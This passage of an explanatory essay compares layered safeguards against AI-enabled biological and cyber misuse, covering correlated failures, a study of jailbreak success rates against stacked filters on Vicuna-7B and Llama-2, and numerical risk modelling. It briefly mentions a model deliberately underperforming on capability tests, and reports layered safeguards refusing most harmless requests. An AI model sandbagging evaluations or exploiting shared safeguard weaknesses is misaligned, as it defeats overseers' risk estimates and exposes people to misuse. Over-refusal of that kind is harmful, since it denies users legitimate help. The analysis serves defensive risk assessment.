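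Response times vary widely. Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 within a day but needed another two and a half weeks to add a new classifier. OpenAI's agents were still reaching the internet at least six weeks after they first did. Once somebody downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't close the pathway, so d keeps growing until it covers the whole year.

### If the new pathway avoids the resource too

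Set B did well because an attacker with a downloaded model still had to order DNA. Suppose instead that the 20 attackers make their own DNA on an old benchtop machine with no screening. Set A's total stays at 20.08, but set B's becomes

80 × 0.006 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.48

The break-even time lengthens to about 13 days. Set B is still the better choice if the pathway stays open longer than that, but on the new pathway it now depends on a single layer that fails 3 times in 10. If the attackers also chose a disease that the countermeasures didn't cover, set B's total would be 20.48, slightly worse than set A's.

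### Layers that fail together

The comparison has so far assumed that the layers fail independently on the pathways they cover. Engineers often correct for shared weaknesses with the beta-factor model, where β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and take out the other components too. For two layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

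β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If p is 0.1 and β is 10 per cent, the shared part is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. The probability that both layers fail is therefore about 0.018, nearly twice the 0.01 given by multiplying p by itself.

The correction grows with the number of layers. With the same β, set A's three layers all fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107, so the expected number of successes is 1.07 a year instead of 0.1. Ten layers would do hardly better than three, because the shared part stays at 0.01 however many there are. Set A is therefore already worse than set B, which has 0.6 expected successes a year, before any new pathway opens. A shared fraction of just over 5 per cent would erase set A's initial advantage. This assumes that set B's layers fail independently, which is plausible for a filter, a DNA supplier and a vaccine.

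Five per cent is low compared with what engineers have found in the oil industry. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. An earlier handbook had assumed a β of 5 to 7 per cent for valves, detectors and sensors, but the review suggested 11 to 20 per cent. Results differed a great deal between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. It is therefore risky to use a β from another plant, let alone from another industry.

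### Measuring shared failures in AI

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the dependence as a correlation ρ between the failures of two layers:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of only 0.09 gives 0.018, the same as in the beta-factor example, and would be easy to miss in a small test.

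Researchers tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models, using automated attacks and 100 harmful requests. Against Vicuna-7B, the less cautious model, attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time with no added safeguard. A separate guard model that judged prompts and answers cut the success rate to 3 per cent. Another safeguard cut it to 65 per cent, and the other five made no clear difference.

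Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six layers together. Multiplying the six individual failure rates would have predicted a combined rate of at most about 0.2. A more careful prediction, based on the requests that got past every layer in separate tests, was 0.47. The measured rate was 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the best single layer. Adding layers also hindered ordinary use. All seven together refused 83 per cent of a set of harmless requests, though the separate tests had suggested 60 per cent.

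The cause of the overlap was less clear. No two safeguards' failures were noticeably more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of the correlation arose because the model readily complied with some requests and tended to refuse others, regardless of the safeguards around it. Accounting for these differences between requests removed 71 per cent of the correlation on Vicuna-7B and 34 per cent on the more cautious Llama-2. The protected model can therefore itself be the common cause of failures, and replacing one filter with another would not remove that cause. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

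Using different suppliers helps less than people might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failure. In a larger test with twelve models, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent failures. Diversity helped in both studies, but the failures were still far from independent.

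Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about seven methods for making models behave safely. If ten methods each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is still 1 in 10. From a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the seven methods would fail under the same conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a developer unwilling to accept a less useful model. They recommend favouring research on methods with unusual weaknesses, even if those methods fail more often. The three-layer calculation supports this, since set B's layers are individually worse than set A's but have less in common.

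For any two safeguards, an analyst can look for a shared weakness of these kinds:

| What they share | Safeguards that might fail together |
|---|---|
| Base model | A chatbot and a filter fine-tuned from the same original model |
| Training data | Two text classifiers trained on the same examples |
| Trigger | DNA screening software and a customer check that happens only after the software flags an order |
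| Operator | Filters, account checks and a stop switch that one team can turn off |
| Infrastructure | Isolation from the internet and isolation between agents, if both rely on one server |

A shared weakness does the most damage when an attacker has to get past every layer, but it can help defenders when an attacker needs only one of several suppliers to make a mistake. If ten DNA suppliers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a particular dangerous order, an attacker who tries them all has a 65 per cent chance of finding one that fills it. If all ten use the same database and miss the same orders, the chance is 10 per cent. It therefore makes sense for suppliers to share a database of dangerous sequences, as long as each also has a check that doesn't depend on it.

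### Attackers who choose, and a rate that nobody knows

An attacker who finds a fault in one safeguard will look for others with the same fault, so a β estimated from accidental failures may be too low for AI safeguards. In the worst case, a new pathway acts as a common cause with a β of 100 per cent for every pathway-bound layer.

The failure probabilities also depend on the attacker. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second automated attack method with about a thirtieth of the search effort, the guard model let through 19 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for the first method. An analyst who had tested only the first method would have underestimated the probability of failure against the second by a factor of about six.

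The 80/20 split of attackers will also change as word of the new pathway spreads. All 100 might use it, which would give 100 successes a year with set A and 6 with set B. And more people might try once they saw that success was likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not yet include this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

The least certain number is how often new pathways open. But its effect on the two sets is very unequal. Suppose that each new pathway stays open for 30 days and draws 20 attempts a year's worth of traffic while it lasts, as before:

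| New pathways a year (illustrative) | Successes a year, set A | Successes a year, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0.96 |

A fortyfold change in the unknown rate at which such pathways open changes set A's total about 25-fold and set B's by less than a factor of two. The totals are equal when one pathway opens every three years, so the analyst can choose between the sets by judging whether pathways open more often than that. Given how many have opened in 2026 alone, this is much easier than predicting the number of attacks. The totals themselves are unreliable, but the comparison can still be correct when they contain large errors.

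### The dispute over quantifying AI risk

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI want to go well beyond a rough comparison of safeguards and estimate the risk numerically. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage. They first use statistics and past incidents to set a baseline without AI, which a specialist reviews. A panel of specialists then re-estimates most of the quantities for attackers who have a model that can do tasks of a given difficulty, giving a best guess and a range for each. A computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. A developer could then claim, for example, that "a model with this test score has a 90 per cent chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage a year", and a regulator could compare that estimate with a limit.

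US aviation guidance already sets such a limit, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. People can also see when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks and losses stay flat, its makers have to revise it, whereas someone who predicted a "significant" increase can still claim to be right. Touzet and colleagues add that analysts can use numbers to identify the step where another safeguard would do the most good, and to state how confident they are.

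The strongest reason to quantify the remaining risk is that people already make decisions that depend on it. A company that buys a third filter instead of paying for better DNA screening has implicitly judged that new pathways are rare or that it can close them quickly. If the company writes down its estimate, such as 10 days to close a pathway, critics can dispute that number.

There are also serious objections to calculating this risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can list a power grid's parts and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can break an AI model down in that way. An AI model can also fail in new ways that are missing from the analysts' diagrams. The paper compares modelling AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. It still favours quantifying the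 risk, but in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of single probabilities.

Expert estimates can look more precise than they are. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially exact-looking ones, even when their accuracy is questionable. Murray and colleagues tested one cybersecurity specialist by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent for review, and the specialist objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer can spot altered figures, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right. Because a single risk model can take scarce specialists up to a month of part-time work, the team also had AI models simulate experts. The AI-generated estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts, but not the other.

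The same team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They warn against basing decisions directly on the resulting figures without further validation, partly because AI estimators are still experimental. Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They admit that it is biased towards attacks that have happened before, which is a particular weakness when assessing new pathways.

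Risk models can also have common-cause failures. If testers don't try hard enough to bring out an AI model's abilities, or the model deliberately does badly, its scores will be too low, and so will every risk estimate that relies on them. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such an error to matter more than any other number in the calculation.

Part of the disagreement disappears if decisions don't rest on the numbers alone. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A comparable rule for AI could be that protection against any known pathway to mass casualties must not depend on pathway-bound safeguards alone. An auditor could check this from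 the diagram without knowing any frequencies, and set A would fail.

Even after a good calculation, some risk remains that somebody has to accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), considers it feasible to analyse this remaining risk for advanced AI. It explains that in safety-critical industries, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Most of the people exposed to an AI-enabled epidemic would have no say in a developer's decision, which is an argument for letting a regulator set the limit on acceptable risk.

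### Data that would narrow the ranges

Better numbers would have to come mostly from companies' own records. Developers know how many accounts they close for suspected attempts to get dangerous help, and DNA suppliers know how many orders they refuse. If companies published these counts by pathway, they would supply the formula's first input. The counts would miss anyone who used a downloaded model, and would include some researchers and people who were merely curious.

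To estimate patching times, analysts need four dates for each new pathway: when it opened, when somebody noticed it, when the fix was ready and when the fix reached everyone. The Buncefield investigators could reconstruct such a timeline to the minute. AI companies have published dates after a few prominent incidents, which are probably not typical. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* finds few shared measures of how well safeguards perform in practice over time.

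Measuring dependence requires testing safeguards together as well as one at a time. Testers would send the same requests through every layer, record which ones each layer missed, and then attack the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest also running the same tests with no safeguard, repeating them several times, and using more than one kind of attack. Their third run on Llama-2 overturned a clear conclusion they would have drawn from the first two. Data on what it takes to find a jailbreak, such as FAR.AI's, would help show how failure rates change with effort.

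Murray and colleagues propose testing whole risk models by publishing their predictions before running experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Security companies' records could provide another test. One of the team's risk models predicts a large rise in extortion in which criminals both encrypt and steal a victim's data, once AI models can complete nearly all of a particular hacking benchmark. Security companies should notice a rise that large, but linking it to AI would be harder because AI models and attacks are both changing quickly.

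Some of the data will take years to collect. If a company watches for T years and no new pathway opens, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ T a year. Two years without a new pathway would therefore rule out only rates above 1.5 a year. Set A becomes the better choice when pathways open less often than once every three years. To show that the rate is that low, a company would need about nine years without a new pathway, and it would have to be sure that it would have noticed one.
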